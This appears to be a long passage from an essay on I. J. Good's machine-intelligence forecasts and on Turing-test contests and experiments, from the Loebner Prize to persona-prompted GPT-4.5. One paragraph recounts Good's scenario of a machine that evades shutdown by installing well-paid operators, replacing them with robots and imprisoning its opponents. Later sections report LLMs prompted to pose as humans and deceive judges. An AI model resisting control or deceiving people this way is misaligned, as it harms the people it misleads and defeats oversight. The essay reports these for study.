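| An ordinary computer and an information-retrieval system under its control | no separate date | "will have" |
| Connections by miniature radio | no separate date | "might" |

Good based his expectation of parallel working on a comparison with the brain. A neuron needs about a millisecond to recover after firing, so it can fire at most about a thousand times a second. Good assumed a computer would be a million times faster, with a billion pulses per second. But he estimated that the human cortex has about five billion neurons, which can all work at once. If one fast circuit could simulate a million neurons in turn, covering the cortex would take 5,000 such circuits, even before counting each neuron's thousands of connections. Good concluded that the machine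 would probably have to be what he called ultraparallel.

Good thought it "just possible", however, that massive parallelism would prove unnecessary. Neurons are unreliable, so the brain must devote some of its effort to guarding against errors, and a machine with reliable components might need far fewer operations. He left this doubt out of his conclusions, where he wrote that the machine "will need to be ultraparallel" and guessed that only millions of units working together could compete with human recall.

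For the artificial neural net, Good adapted Donald Hebb's theory that a concept corresponds to a cell assembly, a group of neurons that learn to fire together. Good added subassemblies, smaller groups that several assemblies can share and that stay active for a while after an assembly stops firing. Active subassemblies make related assemblies more likely to fire next, and he suggested that the meaning of a statement consists of the subassemblies it leaves active. He hoped that such a net could learn the meanings of words from rewards and punishments, much as a child does, so that its engineers would not have to solve every problem about meaning first.

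Good also expected the machine to work with meanings because this would require fewer links in memory. If any proposition can be worded in a hundred ways, a memory that stored each wording separately would need 100 × 100, or 10,000, links to record that two propositions are connected, while a memory that stored meanings would need one. He admitted that the hundred was a pure guess. He also thought ordinary language would let an instructor teach the machine quickly and later let the machine teach the instructor.

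To avoid having to wire so many neurons together, Good proposed giving many of them a tiny short-range radio transmitter and receiver. Neurons using the same or nearby frequencies would be linked, and closer tuning would make the link stronger. A trainer would reward the machine by improving the tuning of links that had just been useful. Good also sketched a learning rule that doesn't depend on radio. Each link has a fixed set of possible strengths. When the machine uses a link successfully, the link has a small chance of moving up one step, and after a period without use it has a small chance of moving down. Good argued that these chances have to be small because otherwise the strengths would change too quickly for the machine to be useful.

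These expectations give uneven support for the date. Those about the neural net, reinforcement and language describe how someone might build the machine, not when. The two predictions for 1980 come closest to a timetable. By then, computers would be fast enough and successful partnerships between people and computers would make funders more willing to spend, leaving engineers twenty years to build the machine. But Good never presented this as a schedule or estimated how long the building would take once funding was available.

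Good discussed timing more fully in his 1958 lecture, but he didn't give the missing argument for his date. As a reason to doubt early success, he cited the enormous number of neurons in the human cortex, adding that chimpanzees have almost as many. In favour of it, he thought that electronic parts might be a million times as fast as neurons within ten years, and that engineers could choose among designs intelligently, whereas evolution was blind and wasteful. He added that computer programs had already had some limited success, and that people can examine their own conscious thinking, which gives designers a start. These are reasons to believe that machine intelligence is possible, but only the one about electronics involves a date, and that date is for components. Good's forecast of the end of the century was a judgement that he did not derive from any of his premises.

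### Earlier and later dates

The deadline of 2000 was later than the dates Good had given before. In 1958 he gave a range of 1972 to 1988 for a "really useful" artificial brain. He expected such a brain to be useful only when it was nearly good enough to start the explosion, so the two events would come close together. *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, from Coefficient Giving (the new name of the foundation that quoted his lizard argument), also treats the lecture as an apparent forecast of an intelligence explosion within a few decades. In the lizard text, Good guessed that it would all happen in 1978, at a cost of $10^(8.7 ± 1.0), or about $500 million, give or take a factor of ten. The roughly $280 million that he later thought obtainable is within that range.

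Good went from 1978 to the end of the century within two years or so, but the two forecasts may be consistent. Someone whose best guess is 1978 should also think it more likely than not that the machine will exist by the end of 2000. Since Good gave only a lower bound on his probability in 1964, nobody can tell whether he had grown less confident or had just chosen a safer date.

Good (1970) returned to the subject in *Some future social repercussions of computers*, where he sorted computers into thirteen generations, five of them still to come. According to the abstract, he cited his earlier argument as suggesting that an ultraintelligent machine would arrive "within a few decades". That could mean before or after 2000, so he may have kept his earlier forecast or pushed it back slightly. Some readers have since credited the paper with a more exact date, 1993 or 1994, which would still put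 the machine before the end of the century. The abstract gives no year, so that date is unconfirmed.

Most of what people quote from the 1970 paper concerns safety. In the passages that *AI Risk & Opportunity* reprints, Good hoped for a thorough discussion of the implications and safeguards by 1980, and proposed an association to start it. He argued that even a small chance of an early machine justified this, because the consequences would be so large. He thought being ready to switch off the power would not be enough, because the machine could recommend its own operators and see that they were well paid, then replace them with robots, and have its opponents ridiculed and eventually imprisoned. He concluded that people should watch the machines' "motivation", as they should with politicians. He was more worried about control here than in his 1964 paper, where he had left it to a docile machine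 to explain how to control it.

In a 1982 paper, Good wondered whether people had to solve the problems of philosophy before they could design an ethical machine. Philosophers had failed for 2,500 years, so he still would not rule out building the ultraintelligent machine first and asking it to solve them. He was gloomier by 1998. According to Barrat's book *Our Final Invention*, he wrote in autobiographical notes that "survival" in the opening sentence of his 1965 paper should probably be "extinction", because international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over.

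## Public contests, from the Loebner Prize to Eugene Goostman

Turing proposed waiting until the end of the century and then doing the experiment. By 2000, people had been running a version of it for nine years. Hugh Loebner, a New York manufacturer of theatre equipment, had founded the Loebner Prize, an annual contest based on the imitation game. It began in Boston in November 1991 and ran until 2019.

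### Boston, 1991

A committee led by the philosopher Daniel Dennett spent almost two years planning the first contest. Stuart Shieber, a Harvard computer scientist and one of the referees, recounts in *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* (1994) that the members soon realised no program had any chance in the game as Turing described it, so they made it easier. Each program and each person would have a single topic, and the judges had to keep to it. Judges also had to talk naturally, without "trickery or guile".

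The committee recruited its ten judges through a newspaper advertisement that asked for little more than the ability to type. It planned for each judge to spend about fifteen minutes questioning each of six programs and four people. Some of the rented computers failed, which left only two of the four people in the contest, and the organisers cut each conversation to about seven minutes to meet press deadlines. Each judge ranked the eight remaining witnesses from least to most human and drew a line where they thought the machines ended and the people began.

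Five of the ten judges mistook the winning program, by Joseph Weintraub, for a human. The judges made only three such mistakes about the other five programs, so 52 of their 60 verdicts on machines were right. Three judges also mistook Cynthia Clay, who was discussing Shakespeare, for a computer, at least one of them because he or she thought no human could know that much about him.

A program had deceived half of its judges nine years before Turing's date, a better result than he forecast. But Weintraub's chosen topic was "whimsical conversation", which, as Shieber points out, is a style of talking rather than a topic. The program's nonsense could pass as whimsy. Shieber later asked Weintraub how he would unmask his own program. Weintraub suggested typing gibberish to see if the program repeated it later, then asking the same question several times, but the rules prohibited both.

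The shortage of human witnesses also helped the machines. The judges knew that at least two witnesses were human, and after the breakdown exactly two were. A judge who followed the instructions and wrongly marked a person as a machine therefore had to mark a machine as a person. Robert Epstein, the contest's organiser, replied that this could have forced a mistake in only two cases.

### How the programs worked

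Many of the 1991 entries used the methods of Weizenbaum's ELIZA. The programmer writes a list of patterns that might appear in the judge's sentence, with a reply for each. The program finds a pattern that fits and prints the reply, often with the judge's words inserted and the pronouns swapped. If nothing fits, it prints a stock remark or changes the subject. When a judge complained that Weintraub's program was making things difficult and added "aren't you?", the program changed the pronoun without analysing the grammar and returned most of the sentence with "aren't i?" on the end.

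A later program, Rollo Carpenter's Cleverbot, stored what people typed to it on the internet and reused their lines in other conversations, so its lines were all written by humans, but by different people. Another, Fred Roberts's Elbot, openly claimed to be a robot. This was a kind of double bluff, and it left one judge, a Fellow of the Royal Society, unsure whether he was talking to a machine.

The most effective tactic was to have the program imitate someone who could be expected to talk strangely. In the early 1970s the psychiatrist Kenneth Colby tested PARRY, a program that imitated a paranoid patient. Psychiatrists who read transcripts did no better than chance at telling it from real patients, because both ignored questions and changed the subject. Weizenbaum responded with a parody, a "model" of an autistic patient that never answered and, he noted, could run on a typewriter with no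 computer attached.

These methods give a program little understanding of the conversation, so every new message is another chance to make a revealing mistake. If a program has a 90 per cent chance of getting through each exchange undetected, its chance of getting through six is about 53 per cent (0.9⁶), but its chance of getting through thirty is only about 4 per cent. A short time limit therefore helps such a program a great deal.

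### Dartmouth, 2000

The contest nearest to Turing's date took place at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire in early 2000, during a conference on the future of the Turing test. By then judges could ask about anything. According to The Dartmouth's *College hosts computer IQ contest* (2000), they correctly identified humans and machines 91 per cent of the time after five minutes, compared with the maximum of 70 per cent that Turing had forecast, and 93 per cent of the time after fifteen.

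Judges talked to six programs and four people, then ranked all ten from most to least human. The winning program was Richard Wallace's Alice, another pattern-matcher. Asking what the letter M looks like upside down worked well against the programs. A person can picture the answer, but a pattern-matcher can give it only if a programmer anticipated the question.

The programs may have done even worse than the 91 per cent suggests. At least one judge mistook three of the four people for computers, so some of the errors were about people. If we suppose, as before, that judges either recognise what a witness is or guess at even odds, 91 per cent correct means that they recognised 82 per cent of witnesses, whereas Turing's figure implies at most 40 per cent.

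The Dartmouth did not give the number of judges, but the gap is too wide for this to matter much. With only five judges, and so fifty verdicts, a true rate of 70 per cent would produce a score of 90 per cent or more less than once in a thousand contests. (That treats the verdicts as independent, which is a little generous, since each judge gave ten.)

James Moor, the Dartmouth philosopher who ran the event, saw no dramatic improvement on earlier programs. In *The status and future of the Turing test*, Moor (2001) concluded that the contest and the lack of any serious competitor from AI research had both disconfirmed Turing's prediction. The second reason was necessary because a contest can test only the programs that people enter, and few leading researchers wanted to enter. Salon (2003) quotes Moor as explaining that many of them worked on projects unrelated to human language. Marvin Minsky,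 a founder of the field, offered a prize to anyone who could stop the contest, and Loebner replied that this made Minsky a co-sponsor.

Turing's forecast failed by its date. A well-funded laboratory might have done better than Wallace did, but it would have had to close a gap of 21 percentage points, and nobody produced such a program. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* also says there is little doubt that Turing would have been disappointed by where things stood at the end of the century.

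Moor made his own forecast at the contest. He thought it would be "a long, long time" before any program fooled someone after five minutes of conversation, but one did so less than nine years later.

### Reading, 2008

In October 2008 the contest moved to the University of Reading, where Kevin Warwick, a professor of cybernetics, and Huma Shah organised it around the five minutes of questioning in Turing's forecast. Shah (2009) describes the format as a first-impression game. Developers submitted thirteen programs, eleven of them over the web, and five programs competed in the final. Each judge in the final had five minutes in total to talk to a program and a person side by side.

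Elbot won by deceiving three of twelve judges, or 25 per cent. Science 2.0's *Machine almost passes the Turing test* (2008) reported that every finalist deceived at least one judge. Shah and Warwick (2010), in *Testing Turing's five minutes, parallel-paired imitation game*, accepted that no machine had reached 30 per cent. With twelve judges, one more deceived judge would have taken Elbot to 33 per cent.

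The philosopher Luciano Floridi and his colleagues, who had served as judges, wrote that the machines were easy to spot. Warwick and Shah (2015), in *Passing the Turing Test Does Not Mean the End of Humanity*, replied that Floridi's team had been right in only five of its nine tests. If so, judges can find the machines obvious and still do little better than guess, although nine tests are too few to prove this.

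Contests like this one are adversarial, since programmers spend years looking for tricks that work and judges know there is a machine to catch. But the results are hard to compare from year to year because the rules kept changing. In 2003, according to ZDNet's *Bots fail to live up to Turing Test*, nine judges spent five minutes with each of ten machines and two people. Rounds lasted more than twenty minutes per pair of witnesses from 2004 to 2007, five minutes in 2008 and twenty-five minutes from 2010. A Slashdot commenter who described the 2010 contest thought programs had no chance in a round that long. Suzette, that year's winner, got stuck in the first round and repeated whatever the judge typed.

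### Eugene Goostman

Warwick and Shah staged further tests outside the Loebner Prize, at Bletchley Park in 2012 and at the Royal Society in London on 6 and 7 June 2014. Eugene Goostman, a program that Vladimir Veselov and his colleagues began developing in 2001, did best in London. It simulates a 13-year-old boy from Odessa, Ukraine. Veselov explained in the University of Reading's *Turing Test success marks milestone in computing history* (2014) that a boy of that age can claim to know about any subject, but people don't expect him to know everything.

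The university announced that Eugene was the first program to pass Turing's test, having convinced 33 per cent of the judges that it was human. The university used 30 per cent as the pass mark, though Turing had given that figure as a forecast.

Thirty judges each talked to all five programs once, always alongside a different person, making 150 games. A judge had five minutes in total to talk to the program and the person, and then marked each one as human, machine or unsure. Warwick and Shah write in *Can machines think?* (2015) that judges could reread both conversations before deciding. But in *The importance of a human viewpoint on computer natural language capabilities* (2016), they write that the screen went blank and judges had to rely on first impressions.

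The 2015 paper prints the ten conversations that earned Eugene its score. Each judge sent it only four to nine messages. Eugene asked where the judge was from in all ten conversations and about the judge's job in seven. No judge noticed the repetition because nobody met Eugene twice. Eugene also seems to have reacted to exclamation marks. One judge opened with "greeting!" and Eugene replied "Calm down, please." When the same judge mentioned working at a curry stall, again with an exclamation mark, Eugene asked the judge not to shout.

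### Counting to ten

The count of ten judges out of thirty is correct, but the university described it incorrectly. Six of the ten marked Eugene as human. The other four marked it as unsure, which the organisers counted as failing to identify it correctly.

Thirty games also leave a lot of room for chance. For a proportion p observed in n games, a standard 95 per cent interval (the Wilson interval) is

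[ p + z²/2n ± z√( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

For p = 1/3 and n = 30 this gives 0.352 ± 0.160, or about 19 to 51 per cent. The true correct-identification rate could therefore be anywhere from 49 per cent, about what judges would get by guessing, to 81 per cent.

Eugene was also the best of five programs. Elbot scored 27 per cent, JFred 20, Ultra Hal 13 and Cleverbot 7. If all five had been equally good, with a true rate equal to their average of 20 per cent, at least one would still have reached Eugene's ten out of thirty about 27 per cent of the time. The best scores rose from 25 per cent in 2008 to 29.17 per cent in 2012, according to the organisers' page *Eugene Goostman has done it again!*, and 33 per cent in 2014. Warwick and Shah see steady improvement in these scores, but differences this small could easily be luck.

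The score depends even more on what counts as a correct identification. Turing's interrogator could not answer "unsure" or call both witnesses human. Four of the six judges who marked Eugene as human also marked the other witness as human, although the organisers had told them that one of the two was a machine.

The published marks show roughly what would have happened if every judge had had to choose. Seventeen judges identified both witnesses correctly, and three more leaned the right way, being right about one witness and unsure about the other. Of the three who leaned the wrong way, two had swapped the witnesses, and one took the person for a machine and was unsure about Eugene. The remaining seven gave both witnesses the same mark, so they would have had to guess. If half of their guesses were right, the correct-identification rate would be 23.5 out of 30, or 78 per cent. For the rate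 to fall to 70 per cent, at least six of the seven would have had to guess wrong, and the chance of that is about 6 per cent.

| What counts as an error | Errors in 30 games | Correct-identification rate |
|---|---|---|
| Judge marks Eugene as human | 6 | 80% |
| Judge marks Eugene as human or unsure (organisers' count) | 10 | 67% |
| Judge fails to identify both witnesses | 13 | 57% |
| Judge has to choose (reconstruction) | about 6.5 | 78% |

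Warwick and Shah considered the 13 errors in the third row but reasonably preferred 10, because they did not want to credit a machine for a person's poor performance. Their treatment of "unsure" is harder to defend. Cleverbot once sent no replies, apparently because of a technical fault, and the judge marked it "unsure", which their rule counted as a point for Cleverbot. They accept that a machine could therefore pass by staying silent, or even while switched off, and use this to argue that passing is not evidence of human-level intelligence, but it is a better argument for changing the rule.

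### Objections and replies

Critics objected most often to the character. Physics Today's *Competition claims a computer has passed the Turing test* (2014) summarises the complaint that posing as a 13-year-old Ukrainian excused Eugene's odd replies. Warwick and Shah correctly answer that Eugene never revealed its supposed identity in most of the ten conversations; it mentioned being a boy or coming from Ukraine in only four. But bad grammar and cheek can also convey a character. Four of the six judges who thought Eugene was human also thought it was not a native English speaker. The organisers had warned judges that the hidden people might include children and non-native speakers, which made such a character easier to believe.

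Other critics talked to Eugene themselves. The Moscow Times (2014) asked an online version "how's it going?" and got the answer "I don't know how". Warwick and Shah reply that someone who already knows they are talking to a program is not playing Turing's game, and that the online version may differ from the one in the contest. Both points are fair, but the contest transcripts contain replies that are just as bad, and some judges accepted them.

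Murray Shanahan, a professor at Imperial College London, said that the test had obviously not been passed because human-level AI was still very far away, and that Turing would have wanted much longer conversations. Warwick and Shah reply that Turing mentioned no length other than five minutes and never offered the game as a test of human-level intelligence. Their argument is stronger on the 1950 forecast, which specifies five minutes. But they concede that a jury of twelve experts would probably have caught the machines, and that programs were a long way from lasting thirty minutes. Veselov did not consider Eugene a leap forward for AI, according to RUSSOFT's *Did 'Eugene Goostman' Pass the Turing Test?* (2014).

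The London event did not fulfil the 1950 forecast, because it came fourteen years after the date, and it is doubtful whether it met the other conditions. The conversations lasted five minutes, as Turing had specified, and the questions were open. The judges were less typical of his "average interrogator", since most were very well educated and they included three professors, though this should have made Eugene's task harder. The main difficulty is the score, which falls within Turing's 70 per cent only if "unsure" counts as a mistake or if errors about the human witness count too. Even on the organisers' count, thirty games are too few to show that an average interrogator would be right no more than 70 per cent of the time.

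## Controlled experiments with language models

The 2014 contest in London had too few games and too many "unsure" verdicts to settle whether a program had reached Turing's 70 per cent figure. In 2023 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists at the University of California San Diego, began a series of experiments with hundreds of games each and no "unsure" option.

Most of the machines Jones and Bergen tested were large language models, neural networks trained on very large amounts of text to continue text. Such a model receives a prompt (a set of written instructions) and the conversation so far, then generates the next message rather than choosing from a list of prewritten replies. A different prompt gives it a different character. They also included a modern copy of ELIZA, the pattern-matching program that Weizenbaum described in 1966.

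### One witness at a time

The first experiment, which Jones and Bergen (2023) describe in *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?*, ran on a public website. Volunteers recruited through social media questioned a single witness for up to five minutes and then said whether it was human. Over 4,730 games, they judged OpenAI's GPT-4 human 6 per cent of the time with the worst prompt and 49.7 per cent with the best. The best prompt described someone young and sassy who typed in lowercase, misspelled words, was bad at maths and wouldn't try very hard to prove they were human. Asking for fewer spelling mistakes seemed to cut the rate from 50 to 35 per cent, although only 57 games used that version.

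The website mainly searched for good prompts, sending extra games to whichever versions were winning. The winner of such a search may owe some of its score to luck, like the best of the five programs in London. So Jones and Bergen (2024), in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, adapted the winning prompt and tried it on new people. They preregistered the experiment, putting their hypotheses and planned analysis on record before collecting the data.

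The researchers recruited 500 people through Prolific, a site for paid research participants. Each played one game, either as a human witness or as an interrogator randomly assigned to question GPT-4, the older GPT-3.5, ELIZA or a person. An instant reply would have exposed a machine, so the software delayed each of the machine's messages by roughly 0.3 seconds per character, plus some time for reading and thinking. It also made interrogators wait about as long to be matched with a machine as with a person.

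Interrogators judged GPT-4 to be human in 54 per cent of games, GPT-3.5 in 50 per cent and ELIZA in 22 per cent. They judged real people to be human in only 67 per cent. To compare this with Turing's figure, we need the verdicts on both kinds of witness. Interrogators were right about GPT-4 in 46 of 100 games and about people in 68 of 101, so their correct-identification rate was

(46 + 68) / 201 ≈ 57 per cent.

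The same calculation works for the other two-party experiments if we weight people and machines equally. Jones, Rathi and colleagues (2025) added the last experiment, a replication with undergraduates and a newer model, GPT-4o, in the published version of the 2024 paper, which has the same title.

| Interrogators | Machine | Machine judged human | People judged human | Correct-identification rate |
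|---|---|---|---|---|
| Website volunteers (2023 paper) | GPT-4, best prompt | 50% | 66% | 58% |
| Website volunteers (2023 paper) | ELIZA | 22% | 66% | 72% |
| Prolific participants (2024 paper) | GPT-4 | 54% | 67% | 57% |
| Prolific participants (2024 paper) | ELIZA | 22% | 67% | 73% |
| Undergraduates (2025 paper) | GPT-4o | 77% | 71% | 47% |

The 2024 experiment is the first preregistered, controlled study in which a machine met Turing's figure, about 24 years after his date. The result of 57 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval from about 50 to 63, is comfortably above that figure. GPT-4 could probably have met it in 2023 too, but the evidence from that year is weaker because the experimenters were still choosing among prompts as the results came in.

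Jones and Bergen considered Turing's 30 per cent benchmark arbitrary and preferred 50 per cent, the score at which interrogators do no better than chance at spotting the machine. They concluded that GPT-4 had passed by that standard. This is doubtful because, in a two-party test, 50 per cent is the right comparison only if interrogators also judge half of the real people to be human. These interrogators judged two-thirds of the real people to be human, significantly more than for GPT-4, so they could tell the two apart to some extent. GPT-4o did better with the undergraduates, who judged it human slightly more often than they did real people.

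### Two witnesses side by side

Turing's forecast was about an interrogator who compares a machine with a person. *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) tests language models in that setup. It appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in May 2026, but the main results had been public since March 2025 in a preprint, *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025).

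They ran the experiment twice, first with 126 psychology undergraduates at their own university and then with 158 people from Prolific. Each participant played eight rounds, four as interrogator and four as the human witness. The interrogator held two conversations on a split screen, sent the first message in each, and had five minutes in total. At the end, or earlier if they liked, interrogators had to pick one witness as the human and say how confident they were. The median game lasted 4.2 minutes, with about eight messages in each conversation.

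After exclusions, 1,023 games remained. No interrogator met the same machine twice, so each result below averages single verdicts from many people. This is a fair reading of Turing's "average interrogator", and a better one than the highly educated panel in London.

GPT-4.5, from OpenAI, and LLaMa-3.1-405B, from Meta, each played with two prompts. (The "405B" means that the model has 405 billion adjustable values, far more than the 10⁹ binary digits in Turing's forecast.) The simpler prompt told the model that it was in a Turing test and had to convince the interrogator that it was human. It also supplied the rules, some recent news and facts that any participant would know, such as the pay. The persona prompt also told the model to play an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Jones and Bergen had chosen this prompt and these two models after trying five prompts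 and seven models in an earlier study.

The baselines were GPT-4o, given only the simpler prompt, and ELIZA. ELIZA was included to check that the interrogators were not all choosing at random. If they were, every machine would win half its games and appear indistinguishable from a person. A low score for ELIZA would show that the interrogators could recognise at least one machine.

| Machine | Win rate | Correct-identification rate | Among undergraduates | Among Prolific participants | Within Turing's 70% overall | At or below 50% overall |
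|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona | 73% | 27% | 31% | 24% | yes | yes |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, persona | 56% | 44% | 55% | 35% | yes | yes |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, no persona | 38% | 62% | 74% | 53% | yes | no |
| GPT-4.5, no persona | 36% | 64% | 72% | 58% | yes | no |
| ELIZA | 23% | 77% | 82% | 73% | no | no |
| GPT-4o, no persona | about 21% | about 79% | 83% | 75% | no | no |

With the persona, both models easily meet Turing's figure. The 95 per cent interval for the correct-identification rate is about 22 to 33 per cent for GPT-4.5 and 38 to 50 per cent for LLaMa. Under the three-party rules that Turing described, a machine first met his figure in a controlled study in 2025.

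Interrogators did much worse than chance against GPT-4.5, so an interrogator who reversed every verdict would have been right 73 per cent of the time. In one sense, then, the model was easy to distinguish from a person, and Jones and Bergen acknowledge that a strict test of indistinguishability might count this as a failure. They reply that one of two competing human witnesses might also regularly seem more human than the other. The problem does not affect Turing's forecast, which sets only a maximum for the rate of correct identification.

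Without the persona, whether the models fall within Turing's 70 per cent limit depends on the group of interrogators. Both models are within it overall and among the Prolific participants, but the undergraduates correctly identified GPT-4.5 in 72 per cent of games (47 of 65) and LLaMa in 74 per cent (39 of 53). Two fewer correct identifications of either model would have brought the undergraduates' rate for it below 70 per cent. The overall results are also uncertain, since the interval for GPT-4.5 extends to 72 per cent.

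Undergraduates did better than the Prolific participants against all six machines. They could ask each other about the latest slang or where to have lunch on campus, which a model was less likely to answer correctly. They also asked more questions about logic and maths. But they were more accurate with almost every type of question, so their choice of questions does not explain much of the difference. They may have paid more attention.

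We can use ELIZA's score to put a rough limit on the effect of inattention. In the worst case, careful interrogators always recognise ELIZA and careless ones always guess. Interrogators were right in 77 per cent of ELIZA's games, so about 47 per cent of the games would have to involve careless interrogators, who would be right half the time by luck. If the share was the same for the other machines, removing the careless games would raise the correct-identification rate for GPT-4.5 without a persona from 64 to about 77 per cent, and for LLaMa from 62 to about 72. Both would then miss Turing's figure. With the persona, the same correction lowers the rates to about 7 per cent for GPT-4.5 and 38 for LLaMa, because guessing pulls every rate towards 50 per cent and theirs were already below it. Inattention might therefore explain the no-persona results, but not the persona results.

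### Fifteen minutes

Turing's own limit of five minutes is short. *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) criticises the three-party study for this and describes a test of about seven minutes in which interrogators correctly identified GPT-4 as the machine in nine games out of ten. Jones and Bergen addressed the time limit with a third preregistered experiment, in which every game lasted fifteen minutes and nobody could stop early. It had 205 participants from Prolific and 396 games, with a median of 22 messages per conversation. OpenAI had retired GPT-4.5 by then, so the experiment used GPT-5 with the same persona prompt.

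GPT-5 won 59 per cent of its games, LLaMa 56 per cent and ELIZA 17 per cent, so interrogators correctly identified them in 41, 44 and 83 per cent of games respectively. Both language models did at least as well as the people they competed against, in games three times as long as Turing allowed.

The extra time may have helped the interrogators a little. Compared with the five-minute games on Prolific, LLaMa's win rate fell from 65 to 56 per cent and ELIZA's from 27 to 17, though neither fall is large enough to rule out chance. GPT-5 also scored lower than GPT-4.5 had, but that could be due to the time limit, the change of model or both. Even if the extra time did help, fifteen minutes was not enough for interrogators to win most of their games against the language models. A pattern-matching program runs out of suitable replies as a conversation goes on, whereas a language model can use everything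 said so far to write its next one.

### What the interrogators went by

Turing imagined an interrogator who asked for a sonnet, a sum and a chess move. In the five-minute games, interrogators made small talk in 61 per cent of games, and in half they asked about opinions, feelings or experiences or tested the witness's sense of humour. Only 12 per cent of games included a question that tested knowledge or reasoning. A game could fall into several categories.

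The interrogators' reasons for choosing a witness were similar. The most common reasons, at 27 per cent, concerned style, such as a typo or a phrase that sounded natural. Another 23 per cent concerned the flow of the conversation, such as whether a witness kept avoiding questions. Many interrogators gave only a feeling as their reason.

Interrogators were most often right when they typed something bizarre, such as random letters, or tried a "jailbreak", a message designed to make a model abandon its instructions. Few people tried either, and those who did may have been better interrogators to begin with. Interrogators were least often right when they asked about the weather or human experiences. In the 2024 two-party experiment, however, Jones and Bergen had found that questions about human experiences were associated with some of the most accurate verdicts, so a question that helps identify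 one model may not help identify a later one.

Not knowing something was a fairly reliable sign that a witness was human, and interrogators who relied on it were right more often than most. Turing expected a machine's skill at arithmetic to reveal that it was not human, and consistently good answers on almost any subject can now do the same.

In the three-party games, neither people who often used chatbots nor people who said they knew how language models work were reliably better at spotting one. So it matters less how familiar with computers we assume Turing's "average interrogator" to be. But practice at the game itself may help, since Jones and Bergen found that people on the 2023 website became more accurate as they played more games.

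### ELIZA's near miss

ELIZA, a program from the 1960s, came close to meeting Turing's forecast for the year 2000. Participants recruited through Prolific picked it as the human in 20 of 73 five-minute games, and two more wins would have put their correct-identification rate just under Turing's limit of 70 per cent. For both groups of participants combined, the 95 per cent interval for that rate is 69 to 83 per cent, so the true rate could be within the limit.

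Turing's figure is therefore modest. ELIZA, a program that swaps pronouns and prints stock remarks, came most of the way to meeting it. If we suppose again that interrogators either see through a machine or guess at random, they saw through ELIZA in about 53 per cent of its games, and a machine meets Turing's figure if they see through it in no more than 40 per cent.

The experiment can't show whether ELIZA would have come as close in 1966. Many of the people who judged it human in 2025 did so because it was nothing like the AI they knew. One explained, "I don't think AI would be so rude." Current chatbots had led them to expect a machine to be polite, fluent and helpful, and ELIZA is none of these. Nobody in 1966 could have reasoned that way. An interrogator then might have expected a computer to be rigid and repetitive and caught ELIZA quickly, or might never have imagined that a computer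 could answer at all and been completely convinced.

In the Dartmouth contest of 2000, judges were right 91 per cent of the time after five minutes, against pattern-matching programs that were newer and more elaborate than ELIZA. ELIZA scored higher than those programs in 2025. The rules and judges were different, so the comparison is loose, but a better program is very unlikely to explain the higher score.

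### Who did the imitating?

The persona prompt raised GPT-4.5's win rate from 36 to 73 per cent. The gap was larger for GPT-4o, which undergraduates judged human 77 per cent of the time with a persona in the two-party experiment, but picked as the human in only 17 per cent of games without one in the three-party experiment. The change of format probably explains some of this gap but not most of it. A sceptic can fairly ask whether the credit for imitating a human belongs to the model or to the people who wrote the prompt.

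Jones and Bergen reply that every AI system needs instructions of some kind. People wrote ELIZA's rules too, and a language model with no prompt would lose simply because it would admit to being an AI. They add that developers could train the same behaviour into a model, making the persona prompt unnecessary, and that nobody would then draw a different conclusion.

Success with a persona prompt is enough to defend Turing's forecast. He predicted that people would be able to program computers to play the imitation game well, and a persona prompt is a short program in English. He never required the computer to work out for itself what sort of person to be.

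It is weaker as a claim about what the models can do alone, and the experimenters partly concede this. The simpler prompt told the models what the game was and what they had to achieve, but they still did much worse with it. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says that the models can appear humanlike but may be less able "to figure out what it would take to appear human-like".

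A later experiment suggests that this gap is closing. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, ran a three-party test in Finnish. They described the experiment to ChatGPT 5.2 and asked it to suggest a prompt. It proposed the persona of a Finnish student or working adult, aged 18 to 35, who writes briefly, hesitates, forgets details and is sometimes sarcastic. They added only an instruction to match the length of the human witness's answer. The judges, who had no time limit, were right in 17 games and wrong in 16. Three more games were not counted because the judges were too uncertain. The researchers had preregistered the prediction that judges would do better than chance.

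With only 36 games, the judges' true accuracy could be anywhere from about 35 to 67 per cent, and the instruction about length may have helped the machine. But the model came up with the character itself, though only when asked to, and the character resembles the one that Jones and Bergen had arrived at by trial and error.

The persona may also have made the comparison unfair, because nobody coached the human witnesses. Jones and Bergen suggest that people might have matched GPT-4.5 if they had also been told to act like an introverted 19-year-old who uses slang, so some of its lead over them may be due to its instructions. Coaching the human witnesses would need to have a very large effect to raise the correct-identification rate from 27 to above 70 per cent.

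A machine with an invented persona also has an advantage because interrogators cannot check it against a real person. Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026), in *Who are you?*, removed this advantage by having a system imitate one of them, using ten years of that person's messages, with friends and colleagues as interrogators. The interrogators picked the real author in 13 of 20 rounds, but 20 rounds are too few to rule out either guessing or a true success rate well above 70 per cent.

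### A test of humanlikeness

In *Has AI Succeeded?*, Rapaport (2026) distinguishes three views of results like these. Some people think that language models have passed the test and so show signs of intelligence, some think that they have passed without being intelligent, and others deny that they have passed. Jones and Bergen believe that the models have passed, but they see the test as a measure of humanlikeness that bears only indirectly on intelligence. They suggest that intelligence was the most obvious thing a machine lacked in 1950, so an interrogator would naturally have tested for it, but that other differences between machines and humans mattered more once machines were good at chess and arithmetic.

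The baselines support this reading. Without a persona prompt, GPT-4o scored almost the same as ELIZA, even though it can write essays and computer programs and ELIZA can't. A lack of intelligence relative to ELIZA therefore can't explain GPT-4o's score. The persona prompt didn't make any model more intelligent either, yet its effect on scores was larger than the difference between any two models given the same prompt.

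The Turing test measures how well a witness fits the interrogator's idea of a person, and how badly it fits their idea of a machine. This explains how GPT-4.5 could beat real people, who don't always behave as others expect people to. Scores can also change as people's expectations change, even if the machines stay the same.

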